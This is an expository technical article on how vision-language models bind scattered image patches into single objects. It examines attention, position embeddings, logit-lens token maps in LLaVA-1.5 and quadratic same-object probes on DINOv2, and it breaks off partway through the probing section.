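# How vision-language models combine separated image patches into one object

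## Image patches, visual encoders and what it means to join patches into an object

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text in reply. These models caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Most of them first cut the image into a grid of small equal squares, called patches, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. A reasonably large object covers many patches. A zebra in the foreground might cover a hundred, and the grid doesn't mark which ones belong to it. To count the zebras in a picture, or to report that the one on the left is lying down, a model needs some internal record of which patches go together.

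### From image to answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides the usual design into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. In many open models, this mechanism is a small network called the connector, which converts the encoder's output into inputs the language model can process. For example, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA-1.5 from the existing encoder CLIP, the existing language model Vicuna and a two-layer connector.

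The encoder is a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language processing with as few changes as possible in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). LLaVA-1.5 feeds it images of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts these into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all, each 14 pixels on a side. With three colour values per pixel, a patch holds 588 numbers, and one learned matrix, the same for every patch, maps them to a vector of 1,024 numbers. That vector is the patch embedding, and the term still applies after later layers change it. The encoder adds to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the patch's position in the grid, then passes the whole set through 24 layers.

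In each encoder layer, self-attention lets patches exchange information, and then a small feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each patch separately. Attention is therefore the only way one patch can affect another inside the encoder, so if the encoder joins patches into objects, it must do so through attention.

The connector also works on one patch at a time, so it cannot group anything that the encoder left ungrouped. It resizes each of the 576 vectors to the width of Vicuna's word embeddings. The language model then receives the vectors as a list, followed by the words of the question, and generates the answer one token at a time. The language model has its own attention layers, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and some of the grouping could happen there instead.

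### How attention moves information

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the form of attention on which these models rest:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Three learned matrices turn each patch embedding into three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain these vectors, with one row per patch. The dot product of patch $i$'s query with patch $j$'s key gives a score. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, stops the scores from growing with that number. The softmax exponentiates the scaled scores for patch $i$ and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Patch $i$ then receives the average of all the values under those weights. If the scaled scores for three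 patches were 2, 2 and 0, their weights would be about 47%, 47% and 6%.

Queries and keys therefore determine which patches a patch reads from, and values determine what information it takes from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that these two choices are separable, which is why an experimenter can edit one and leave the other alone. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. A "Large" vision transformer, like the one in LLaVA-1.5, has 16 heads per layer. One head can match patches by texture while another gathers information from adjacent patches, whereas a single head would have to average the two.

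Each attention or MLP block adds its output to a patch's vector instead of replacing the vector. The residual stream is this running sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. It carries information between layers, so layer 20 can still read what layer 8 added unless a block in between removes it.

### Three ways for patches to be apart

A transformer takes a list, so the encoder has to read the grid off in some order. The usual order is that of a printed page, left to right and top to bottom. Counting from zero, the patch at row $r$ and column $c$ of LLaVA-1.5's grid gets index $24r+c$. Row 10, column 5 is patch 245. The patch directly below it is patch 269, so two squares that share an edge sit 24 places apart in the list. Patches 263 and 264, on the other hand, are neighbours in the list and lie on opposite edges of the image, 263 at the right end of row 10 and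 264 at the left end of row 11. (The encoder also carries one extra vector for the image as a whole, the class token, which makes 577 positions. These indices leave it out.)

The patches are separated only in the sequence, since they are adjacent in the image. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat this separation as a difference between machine and human vision, a claim that comes up again with their experiments on LLaVA-1.5.

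Patches within one visible region can also be far apart. If a zebra is seen side-on, with its nose at column 2 and its tail at column 20, the two ends are far apart in the image itself, whatever the order of the list, but an unbroken run of zebra patches connects them. A model could join nose to tail in small steps, with each patch passing information to the next, or it could match them directly across the whole animal.

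If a tree trunk in front of the zebra covers columns 10 to 12, the head and the rump become separate fragments, and no chain of neighbouring zebra patches links them any more. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, review how people cope with this. In the account they describe, vision first forms a mosaic, in which each connected set of visible parts makes one group, and then groups the disconnected pieces and fills in what the obstacle hides. Psychologists call the filling-in amodal completion, because the hidden part belongs to the percept although nobody sees it. Behavioural evidence shows that a partly hidden object primes people's later responses as its complete form would, rather than as its visible pieces would, and that this effect takes time to appear.

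Two fragments can be close together, and two parts of a single region can be far apart, so an experiment that varies only distance does not test whether a model can join fragments.

### Why a gap in the sequence is no obstacle in itself

Leave out the position vectors for a moment. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the patch embeddings, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $PX$ holds the same rows in another order. The queries become $PQ$, the keys $PK$ and the values $PV$. The table of scores becomes $PQK^{\top}P^{\top}$, which is the old table with its rows and columns shuffled alike. Softmax works row by row and passes the shuffle through, and $P^{\top}$ cancels against the $P$ in front of $V$. What remains is

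$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX)=P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$$

Reordering the inputs to self-attention only reorders its outputs. The MLPs act on each patch separately, so the whole stack of layers has the same property. Without position information, the encoder treats its patches as an unordered set, in which patch 245 is no nearer to 246 than to 269. Vaswani and colleagues point out that self-attention links any two positions in a constant number of steps, whereas a convolutional network, which combines small neighbourhoods, may need many layers to link distant positions.

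Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, tested whether the order of the patches affects accuracy. They trained vision transformers with the patches listed in six different orders, including row by row, column by column and in a spiral, and the models learned position embeddings for each order. Accuracy stayed at about 37.5% on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled photographs, and 46.5% on a set of satellite images, whatever the order. Order did affect accuracy in models that save computation by restricting or replacing full attention. With the spiral order, the accuracy of one such model, Transformer-XL, fell by 6.43% on ImageNet-1K.

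The argument applies to the encoder but not to the language model, where the flattened order does have consequences. Vicuna masks its attention so that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and it numbers the visual embeddings by their place in the list. Patch 269 can therefore attend to patch 245, but not the reverse.

Without position information, an encoder could not distinguish an image of a zebra from the same patches scattered at random. Dosovitskiy and colleagues therefore add a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each patch according to its place in the list. Before training, these vectors carry no information about rows and columns, so the encoder has to learn from images that patches 245 and 269, for example, touch. It evidently does, because when Li and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5's trained position embeddings to two dimensions and plotted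 them, distinct rows and columns appeared.

Other encoders, such as those in the Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models, use two-dimensional rotary embeddings. These rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. In the smallest case, with the four numbers of a query written as two complex numbers $q_x$ and $q_y$, and likewise for the key, the score between two patches is

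$$\mathrm{Re}\left[q_x k_x^{*}\,e^{i\theta\Delta c}+q_y k_y^{*}\,e^{i\theta\Delta r}\right]$$

where $\Delta c$ and $\Delta r$ are the differences in column and row, $\theta$ is a fixed constant and the star marks the complex conjugate. For patches 245 and 269 the differences are no columns and one row. For 263 and 264 they are 23 columns and one row. The place in the list has dropped out of the formula altogether.

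### Patch binding, feature binding and the problem in psychology

Patch binding means representing which patches belong to the same individual object. Feature binding means representing which features, such as a colour and a shape, belong to the same object. A model could group every patch of a mug correctly and still report the colour of the plate beside it as the mug's colour. It could also attach "red" to "mug" without representing which patches the mug covers.

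The idea of binding comes from the study of the brain. Treisman (1996) observed in *The Binding Problem* that perception spreads the parts and properties of objects over many neurons, so some mechanism has to tie together those that belong to each object and keep them separate from the rest. In the feature integration theory she had earlier developed with Garry Gelade, that mechanism is attention, in the psychological sense of concentrating on one location rather than the formula above. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) summarises the theory as saying that an object's features are unbound until a person attends to it, and can be swapped with those of other objects.

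Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, brought the problem to machine learning. If a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear, a red apple beside a green pear activates all four, and so does a green apple beside a red pear. The failure to distinguish such scenes by their activity is called the superposition catastrophe. Greff and colleagues divide the task of avoiding it into segregation (forming entities out of raw input), representation (keeping the information about each entity separate) and composition (using the entities in inferences and actions). Patch binding mostly involves segregation, while feature binding mostly involves representation. They argued that the neural networks of the time generalised worse than people because those networks could not bind flexibly.

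Scholte and de Haan (2025) argue in *Beyond binding* that the binding problem may be an artifact of the old picture of the visual cortex, in which separate areas handle colour, shape and motion and something must reunite them. They point out that neurons respond to several features at once and that deep neural networks recognise things well without ever splitting features up and rejoining them. The objection has some force for patches, because colour and texture from one small square start out in the same vector. But it does not address how patches are joined, because an object still spans many vectors. A network can do very well at naming what is in a picture without determining which vectors make up one object.

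### Same category, same individual, and the answer

If two zebras stand so close together that their patches touch, a model can correctly label every striped patch "zebra" without separating the two animals. Each patch $i$ has a category $c(i)$ and shows an individual, or instance, $o(i)$. Patches with the same $o$ always have the same $c$, but when a picture contains two things of the same kind, like the zebras, patches with the same $c$ can have different $o$. Patch binding concerns $o$. In computer vision, the task of finding $c$ is called semantic segmentation, and the task of finding $o$ is called instance segmentation.

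In many pictures, grouping patches by category and grouping them by object give the same result. If a picture shows a single bear on a rock, the patches of the category "bear" are the same as the patches of that particular bear. Evidence for binding therefore has to come from scenes with at least two objects of the same kind, or from some other design that separates category from instance.

Even if a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen model's embeddings, can tell whether two patches belong to the same zebra, the language model might not use that information to answer. A correct answer does not show that it did, because the model could reply "two" after detecting two heads, or because zebras in photographs often come in pairs. Researchers can test this by altering the assignment of patches to zebras inside the model and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

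### The encoder families

Experiments on binding have mostly examined pretrained encoders, which fall into a few families by training method. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text and are trained to match each image to its own caption rather than to other captions. DINOv2 and DINOv3 need no text and learn to give matching outputs for different views of one image, such as two crops of it. MAE learns to fill in masked patches. None of these objectives includes a label for which patch belongs to which individual object, so any patch binding in the encoders is a by-product. The families may differ in how much binding they learn. Matching an image to a caption like "zebras grazing" requires getting the category right but hardly depends on where one animal ends and the next begins, whereas predicting a missing patch from its surroundings might. This is a guess based on the training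 objectives, and it needs to be tested by measurement.

Recent evidence suggests that the encoder doesn't need to be pretrained separately. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026), Brown, Hoang and colleagues trained whole models from scratch on the same data and gave each design the same total computation, including any encoder pretraining. Models whose encoder was trained jointly with the language model from the start answered questions about images as well as models with pretrained encoders did. With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, removing the encoder and feeding patches straight into the language model lowered the average score on visual questions from 44.4% to 39.0%. But moving the encoder's parameters into the first eight layers of the language model, and reserving them for visual input, brought the score to 45.0%.

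Brown and colleagues did not test binding, so the implications for it are inferred. Training an encoder on the language model's errors creates different pressure to separate two zebras than training a CLIP encoder on captions and then freezing it, so findings on the frozen encoder may not carry over. The place to look for binding also changes, because two of the designs have no separate encoder whose output researchers could probe. In the design with vision-only parameters in the early layers, the visual embeddings changed mostly within the first eight layers of the language model, while in the encoder-free design they kept changing through layers 4 to 13.

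## Reading the encoder's layers as words in LLaVA-1.5

Li and colleagues wanted to know how a visual encoder combines patches that belong to one object but are scattered through the flattened list. They first checked whether patches of the same object had similar embeddings. For each encoder layer of LLaVA-1.5, they compressed the patch embeddings to three dimensions and ran K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a preset number of clusters. They set that number to the number of main objects in the picture. The clusters resembled the picture in the early layers. They broke into fragments in deeper layers, whether the algorithm used ordinary distances or compared only the directions of the embeddings.

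This goes against the expectation that binding would appear as patches of one object moving closer together. Li and colleagues attribute it to attention, which mixes content from many patches into each embedding until simple distances no longer track what a patch shows. Compressing the embeddings from 1,024 dimensions to three may also contribute, since three dimensions can keep only a little of the original structure. The researchers then used a method that turns each patch into a word.

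### From a truncated encoder to a grid of words

The logit lens translates an internal embedding into a word. A language model's last step multiplies an embedding by an output matrix, which gives a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next word of the answer. The lens applies the same matrix to an embedding partway through the model, here at the position of an image patch. The results include sensible words, which is a little surprising because ordinary training never rewards them at those positions.

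To examine encoder layer $l$, Li and colleagues delete every encoder layer after it and pass the result through LLaVA-1.5's usual connector. The language model processes the visual embeddings up to its own layer 25, where the lens picks the highest-scoring word for each patch $i$:

$$w_i^{(l)}=\arg\max_{w}\,\bigl[W_U\,T_{25}\bigl(C(X^{l})\bigr)_i\bigr]_w$$

Here $X^{l}$ holds the patch embeddings after encoder layer $l$, $C$ is the connector, $T_{25}$ is the first 25 layers of the language model, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. Repeating this for all 24 encoder layers gives 24 grids of 576 words, called token maps.

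They chose layer 25 of the language model by experiment. On 500 images from GQA, a collection of photographs annotated with the names and positions of their main objects, they counted the patches whose word named an annotated object, and layer 25 stood out for its high count. This choice favours maps full of object names, so the maps show the lens at its best. They also made the choice using the complete encoder, and a different layer might suit a truncated one.

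The published map for a photograph of a bear on a log, again made with the complete encoder, is easy to read. "Bear" fills much of the animal's outline, with an occasional "cub", "ears" or "face", and "rock", "logs" and "water" appear roughly where those things are in the photograph. But "in" appears all over the picture, many squares hold only punctuation or nothing, and a few hold unrelated text such as "kwiet" and "Hinweis".

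To make the grids easier to read, Li and colleagues also colour them by object and call the result a segmentation map. They write a keyword list for each main object by hand. The bear's list is "bear", "head", "eye", "nose" and "paw". A patch whose word is on a list takes that object's colour. For any other patch, the algorithm finds the most frequent word among the eight neighbours, ignoring punctuation and blanks. If there is a tie, it picks the word whose copies lie closest. If the chosen word is on an object's list, the patch takes that object's colour.

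In the bear map, for instance, one patch near the top of the animal has the word "fur", which is not on the bear's list. Three of its neighbours have "bear", three have "in" and two have the fragment "bel". The "bear" patches are a total of four grid steps away and the "in" patches five, so the "fur" patch takes the bear's colour.

### Attribute words first, object names later

Punctuation and blanks dominate the token maps from the earliest encoder layers. On 50 GQA images, Li and colleagues measured the share of patches with attribute words, such as "fur" or "yellow", and with object names, such as "bear" or "rock". Attribute words rise from about layer 5, peak near layer 15 and then drop suddenly as object names replace them.

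A second test used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is in the image, with "yes" correct for half of the questions. The answer came from the token map rather than from the language model's reply. It was "yes" if any of the 576 words matched the object or a listed synonym ("pickup" counts for "truck"), and "no" otherwise. A looser version accepted a match among each patch's three highest-scoring words. Accuracy stayed at around 50% or below until encoder layer 11 or 12 and then climbed steadily. With the complete encoder, accuracy, precision and recall were almost identical to those of the model when it answered normally.

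A map that contains no object names makes the rule answer "no" every time, which scores 50%. This would explain the flat stretch, which Li and colleagues describe as random guessing. The early layers may still hold a good deal of information about objects that does not appear as a matching word.

They infer a two-stage process from the two results. In the first stage, attribute recognition, the shallow and middle layers detect local features such as colour and texture, which many objects share. In the second, semantic disambiguation, the middle and deep layers use attention to combine these features into a specific object category.

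Li and colleagues compare this with three principles from Gestalt psychology, which studied how people see parts as wholes. People group things that look alike (similarity) or lie near each other (proximity), and they mentally complete figures that have gaps (closure). In their account, attention favours similar or nearby patches, and the model then uses knowledge stored in its weights to determine whether patches separated in the list belong to one object.

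### Category words and individual objects

A token map records only the category of each patch, so the patches of two touching zebras would all be labelled "zebra" and given the same colour, and the map could not separate the animals. If the picture contains a single bear, the map could be correct even if the model had not bound any patches together.

The keyword lists also account for some of the grouping in the coloured map. The map groups a nose and a paw together because a person put both words on the bear's list, so it would look the same even if the model attached the paw to the log.

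The vote is another problem because it favours contiguous regions. Suppose a pole one patch wide stands in front of the bear, and its patches get the word "pole", which is on no list. Along the pole's middle, each patch has six neighbours with "bear" and two with "pole". The algorithm would label the pole as bear and join the animal's two halves, with no contribution from the encoder. The smooth, animal-shaped regions in the segmentation maps are therefore weak evidence that the encoder produces such groups. The vote doesn't affect the layer curves or the POPE scores, which use the raw words.

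POPE has a different limitation, in that it ignores how the patches are arranged. One patch anywhere that matches the object's name is enough for a "yes", so randomly shuffling the 576 words of a map would not change any answer.

The sudden fall in attribute words is also harder to interpret than the two-stage account suggests. A token map shows only one word per patch, so a patch that switches from "fur" to "bear" lowers one count and raises the other even if its texture remains just as readable. Evidence from a related model, LLaVA-1.6, suggests that attributes do remain readable. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) compared the rank of an attribute word at an object's patches with the ranks of its competitors, such as "red" against "blue" and "yellow". They fed these comparisons from all language-model layers into a small classifier that had to tell attributes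 the object has from attributes it lacks. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.97 for colour, 0.97 for material and 0.91 for shape, where 0.5 is chance. The language-model layers come after the encoder, by which point object names should have replaced the attribute words.

If the encoder groups patches, attention must be involved, but Li and colleagues did not switch off any attention heads or edit any attention weights in this experiment. Their maps are equally compatible with two explanations. Attention heads might link each bear patch to the other bear patches, or a patch might end up as "bear" by combining a general signal that the picture contains a bear with its own furry texture, without any link to a particular neighbour.

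The Gestalt comparison rests on the architecture more than on the maps:

- **Similarity.** Queries and keys come from different matrices, so a high score need not mean that two patches are alike. A head could just as well learn to send fur patches to snout patches.
- **Proximity.** Li and colleagues tie this mainly to two-dimensional rotary embeddings, which LLaVA-1.5's encoder lacks.
- **Closure.** Their example is a skiing child whose feet are not next to the body in the list. That gap exists only in the list, where it is no obstacle to attention, whereas closure in psychology concerns gaps in the figure itself.

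None of the tests varied similarity, distance or gaps while keeping the rest of the picture the same. Other researchers ran controlled tests of continuity.

### A connector trained only on the encoder's normal output

LLaVA-1.5's connector learned to translate the encoder's normal output. When Li and colleagues cut the encoder off at layer 8, they feed the connector a kind of embedding it never received in training. The lack of object names might mean that the encoder has not yet recognised anything, or that the connector cannot translate the layer-8 embeddings.

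Their reply appeals to the residual stream, the running sum in which the final embedding contains the early one as a term:

$$x^{24}=x^{l}+\sum_{k=l+1}^{24}\Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is what layer $k$ added. In training, the connector has therefore processed $x^{l}$ all along as part of the sum, and they argue that it should have developed the ability to handle early layers.

The equation is correct, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. The connector was trained only on the whole sum. It also has a nonlinear step between its two layers, so its output for a sum differs from the sum of its outputs for the parts. Suppose a hidden unit outputs zero until its input passes 1, and $x^{l}$ and the later layers each contribute 0.6. The complete encoder activates the unit, but the truncated one doesn't, even though $x^{l}$ supplies half of the full input. Later layers can also cancel or rotate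 what earlier layers wrote, in which case the connector has learned to use the corrected version.

Some information does get through, as the attribute words in the middle layers show. It seems reasonable to trust words that appear at a layer more than words that are missing. The account of the first stage depends heavily on missing words, since the claim that the encoder has not identified objects before layer 11 rests on the absence of their names. In their limitations section, Li and colleagues concede that truncated embeddings may not reveal everything an early layer contains. They say that training a separate connector for each encoder layer would be more rigorous, but they left this for later because of the cost.

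Separate evidence suggests that vision encoders recognize objects before their layers can be read as words. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) compared how vision encoders represent pictures of written words with how they represent photographs of the things the words name. The two aligned strongly only in the deepest layers, after the encoders had already developed recognition of objects and of text separately. If LLaVA-1.5's encoder behaves the same way, the rise of object names after layer 11 may partly mark when object information becomes compatible with language, with recognition itself happening earlier. Training a new classifier on each layer would avoid this problem, because the classifier does not need the embeddings to be in the connector's format.

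### How far to trust a word on a patch

Even with the encoder intact, the logit lens misses much of what patches contain. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested it on 15 vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5. For each sampled patch, they showed GPT-5 the image with the patch and its eight neighbours marked, and asked whether any of the lens's top five words related to the marked region. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. By this test, 24% of patches were interpretable with the logit lens, averaged over models and layers. With their own method, which compares a patch embedding with embeddings of words within sentences from about three million image descriptions, 68% were interpretable. So when a token map shows a blank or a stray "in" for a patch, it is often because the lens failed to read what the patch contains.

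The 24% figure slightly understates how reliable the token maps are, because the logit lens works best in late layers and layer 25 of 32 is fairly late. In some of the models, the logit lens reached 60–80% there. Tuned Lens, a variant that learns a correction for each layer, did no better on patches.

A more troubling finding is that even sensible-looking words may not describe what a patch shows. On pictures of written text, Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens tends to return a plausible next word. Where their own method gave "couch", the logit lens gave "es" or "potato", as if completing "couches" or "couch potato". This makes sense, since the output matrix exists to predict what comes next. Next-word prediction may also explain why "on" keeps appearing along the edges of the bear, where a caption could continue "on a log", but nobody has checked this.

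The standard of interpretability is also loose for studying binding. GPT-5 could count a word as interpretable if it was merely associated with the region ("abstract") or named something elsewhere in the picture ("global"). A patch of rock matched to the word "bear" could therefore pass, and that is the error that matters for binding. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the words they found affect the model's behaviour. In November 2026 they also reported a flaw in their method. In some models, a few sentence embeddings were the nearest match for most patches regardless of the image. Rescaling each dimension removed these false matches in the three models they corrected, and interpretability then stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers.

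In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues assembled from separate encoders and language models, most patches already matched relevant words at the language model's input. So with a complete encoder, much of the category information is present before the language model starts. This eases the worry that the language model itself spread "bear" across the animal in the token maps. The language model could have done so because the lens reads a patch after 25 language-model layers, in which patches can pass information to later patches in the list. It is unknown whether an encoder cut off at layer 12 also supplies this much category information.

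Li and colleagues take the near match between map-based and normal POPE scores as proof that the maps faithfully represent the model's object recognition. The match is impressive for such a crude rule, but two methods can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5's normal POPE accuracy in their benchmark runs is 85.96%. Two methods that are each right 86% of the time could agree on as few as 72% of the questions, and would agree on about 76% if their errors were independent. Comparing the answers question by question would be more convincing, but even complete agreement would not show whether the model uses the information that the words reflect.

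Li and colleagues tried deleting the patches with meaningless words, which is a better test of the maps. They trained a small decoder to predict a word directly from each patch's connector output. They then shortened the visual input by keeping one patch from each run of identical words, and in a further version they dropped every patch whose top word was punctuation.

| LLaVA-1.5 input | Visual input removed | POPE | TextVQA |
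|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 0% | 85.96 | 45.01 |
| One patch per run of identical words | 27.83% | 86.00 | 43.16 |
| Same, with punctuation patches also deleted | 58.35% | 85.66 | 35.04 |

Removing the patches that decoded to punctuation barely changed object-presence answers, but it lowered accuracy on TextVQA, a benchmark about text in images, by eight points. Those patches evidently contained information about written text that the decoder missed. Someone inspecting a token map should therefore not assume that an empty-looking patch contains no information.

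Printing only the winning word makes this worse. Veikherman and colleagues tested how well different measures separate the patches inside an object's box from those outside it. The highest probability the lens gave to the object's name had an AUC of only 0.53 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.58 on Qwen2.5-VL. Ranking the name against competing words and combining the layers raised the AUC to 0.90 and 0.81. Adding the attribute test and using attention from the question's words to locate the object gave joint scores of 0.95 and 0.91.

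The models could still answer wrongly when the patches held the right evidence. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that this evidence was present for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's wrong answers about colour, material and shape, and for 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing attention to the object's region corrected 25.2% of the errors where evidence was present, against 12% of those where they had detected none. So a word map can show a red traffic light while the model answers "green". They also found that different kinds of evidence become readable at different language-model layers. In Qwen2.5-VL, material was readable early, while the readability of colour and object identity rose sharply near the end. A map taken at one layer can therefore show one kind of information and miss another.

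### Attempts to make the words more accurate

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, attribute many of the meaningless words to a language bias in the visual embeddings. They collected embeddings of captions and computed the directions along which these vary most, known as the top principal components. They then removed those directions from each patch embedding $v$:

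$$v'=v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl((v-m)\cdot u_i\bigr)\,u_i$$

where $m$ is the average caption embedding and $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are the top components. In their examples, patches that had read as punctuation, "a" or "by" became "bench", "doorway" and "refrigerator". Removing directions from a vector cannot add information about the image, so the content must have been in the patches already, hidden from the lens by a stronger signal.

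The published examples cover 11 patches from four images, too few to say how often the repair works. The repair raised LLaVA-1.5's POPE score only slightly, from 82.8 to 83.8, but reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object from 52.8% to 45.6%. The captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present (recall fell from 77.9% to 75.1%), so some of the improvement may come from the model saying less.

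Training can improve the words more directly. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned models with an extra penalty on the patch words. Let $B$ be the set of patches inside an object's bounding box, $\bar B$ the remaining patches and $p_s(v)$ the probability that the lens assigns to the object's name $v$ at patch $s$ in the last layer. The penalty is

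$$L=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s\in B}\log p_s(v)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\bar B|}\sum_{s\in\bar B}\log\bigl(1-p_s(v)\bigr)$$

The first term raises the probability of "cat" inside the cat's box, and the second lowers it everywhere else. Training adds half of this penalty to the usual loss for predicting text.

To measure the maps, they marked the patches where the described object's words scored above a threshold and compared the marked region with the object's true region. On RefCOCO, a set of images with descriptions of particular objects, the overlap was 59.4% for the original LLaVA-1.5, 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.8% with the penalty. The original model's maps therefore already locate objects to a useful degree, although Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report that such maps often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. On a harder POPE set that asks about commonly seen objects, accuracy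 rose from 86.23% to 90.03% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 92.40% with the penalty. Scores on VQAv2, a benchmark for general question answering, barely changed, at 78.8%, 78.9% and 79.0%.

This is the more promising repair for inspection, since it ties the words to locations and does little harm elsewhere. But the resulting maps describe the retrained model, so they cannot show how the original LLaVA-1.5 came to group its patches. The boxes are also coarse, so if the corner of a cat's box contains carpet, training also pushes the carpet towards "cat".

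The penalty can lower the probability of a correct word when a picture contains two objects of the same kind. Suppose a picture shows two women and the description is "a woman in a blue shirt". The penalty lowers the probability of "woman" on the other woman's patches, although the word is true of her too. A description of the other woman would raise it on those same patches. The patches come before the text in the model's input, so their embeddings cannot depend on which woman the description picks out. The two women's patches can therefore differ in the map only through words that fit just one of them, such as "blue", and "woman" remains a word for both.

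## Testing whether two patches are marked as the same object

A word map can't separate two touching zebras, because the patches of both animals carry the same word. A more direct method is to train a probe to judge from the embeddings of two patches whether they show the same individual. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who made the token maps.) They call the relation IsSameObject. It holds between two patches of one zebra, but not between patches of two zebras or of a zebra and a rock.

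The probe tests the encoder alone, without the connector or language model. Training a new probe for each layer also avoids the translation problem that affects the token maps. Li, Salehi and colleagues tried several kinds of probe because the kind that succeeds suggests how the embeddings store the relation.

### Why the probe has to multiply

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. For two patch embeddings $x$ and $y$, the probes compute the following:

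| Probe | Output | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\sigma(w\cdot x+w\cdot y+b)$ | Evidence from each patch separately, added up |
| Diagonal quadratic | $\sigma\bigl(\sum_m w_m x_m y_m+b\bigr)$ | Agreement within single dimensions |
| Full quadratic | $\sigma(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b)$ | Agreement in combinations of dimensions |
| Pointwise | $p\cdot q$, with $p=\mathrm{softmax}(W_c x+b)$ and $q=\mathrm{softmax}(W_c y+b)$ | Agreement between two labels |

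The linear probe can't express the relation. Suppose each embedding is a single number, +1 for every patch of object A and −1 for every patch of object B. Two A patches sum to +2, two B patches sum to −2, and a mixed pair sums to 0. A threshold at +1 accepts the A pairs but rejects the B pairs, and a threshold low enough to accept the B pairs also accepts the mixed pairs. The product of the two numbers is +1 for any same-object pair and −1 for a mixed pair, so a threshold at 0 classifies every pair correctly.

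Longer embeddings do not rescue the linear probe. If $s(x,y)=w\cdot x+w\cdot y+b$ is the score before the sigmoid, then for any weights

$$s(A,A)+s(B,B)=2\,s(A,B)$$

The mixed pair always lands exactly halfway between the two same-object pairs, so it can never score below both.

The diagonal probe multiplies two patches' embeddings only within each dimension. For example, two-number embeddings could be (1, 0) or (0, 1) for A's patches and (−1, 0) or (0, −1) for B's. The sum of a patch's entries identifies the object, since it is +1 for A and −1 for B. But the diagonal probe can't distinguish the A pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the mixed pair (1, 0) and (0, −1), because its products are all zero for both. The full quadratic probe can sum each patch's entries and then multiply the two sums, which gives +1 for the A pair and −1 for the mixed pair.

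The relation is symmetric, so Li, Salehi and colleagues force $W_2$ to equal $W_1$ with the signs of some rows flipped. Written out, the score is

$$\sum_r s_r\,(w_r\cdot x)(w_r\cdot y)+b,\qquad s_r=\pm 1$$

where $w_r$ is row $r$ of $W_1$. Each row reads one number from each patch, and the probe adds or subtracts their product. An attention score has the same structure, with the query and key matrices in place of $W_1$ and $W_2$. If this probe can read the relation, an attention head in the next layer could in principle use it to send patches to the rest of their object.

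The pointwise probe labels each patch, then compares the labels. With category labels, two patches from different zebras both get "zebra" with high probability, so $p\cdot q$ is near 1 and the probe wrongly treats them as the same object. A second version uses labels for individual objects. These labels are arbitrary (either zebra could be "object 1"), so during training an algorithm matches the probe's labels to the real objects in whichever way fits best.

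### Accuracy on ADE20K

ADE20K is a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues cropped each photograph to 512 pixels square and padded it to 518, so DINOv2 divides it into a 37 by 37 grid of 1,369 patches. Each photograph contains more than 900,000 pairs of patches. In each pass through the training data, they drew 64 patches at random per photograph and trained the probe on the roughly 2,000 pairs among them. Most pairs come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

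On DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe beat every other kind from the middle layers onward. The diagonal probe beat the linear one with the same number of weights, so probe size alone does not explain the gain from multiplying. Because the category probe did worse than the full quadratic probe, Li, Salehi and colleagues conclude that the embeddings contain more than category information, including cues that distinguish two cars of the same make and model.

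That last step is less well supported than the comparison of probes. The embeddings also contain each patch's position, and two patches of one zebra are usually closer together than patches of two zebras. A quadratic probe could therefore beat a category probe by combining "both are zebra" with "both are on the left". *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reports that nearness alone gives an AUC of 0.79 on pairs from same-category objects in COCO, another set of annotated photographs.

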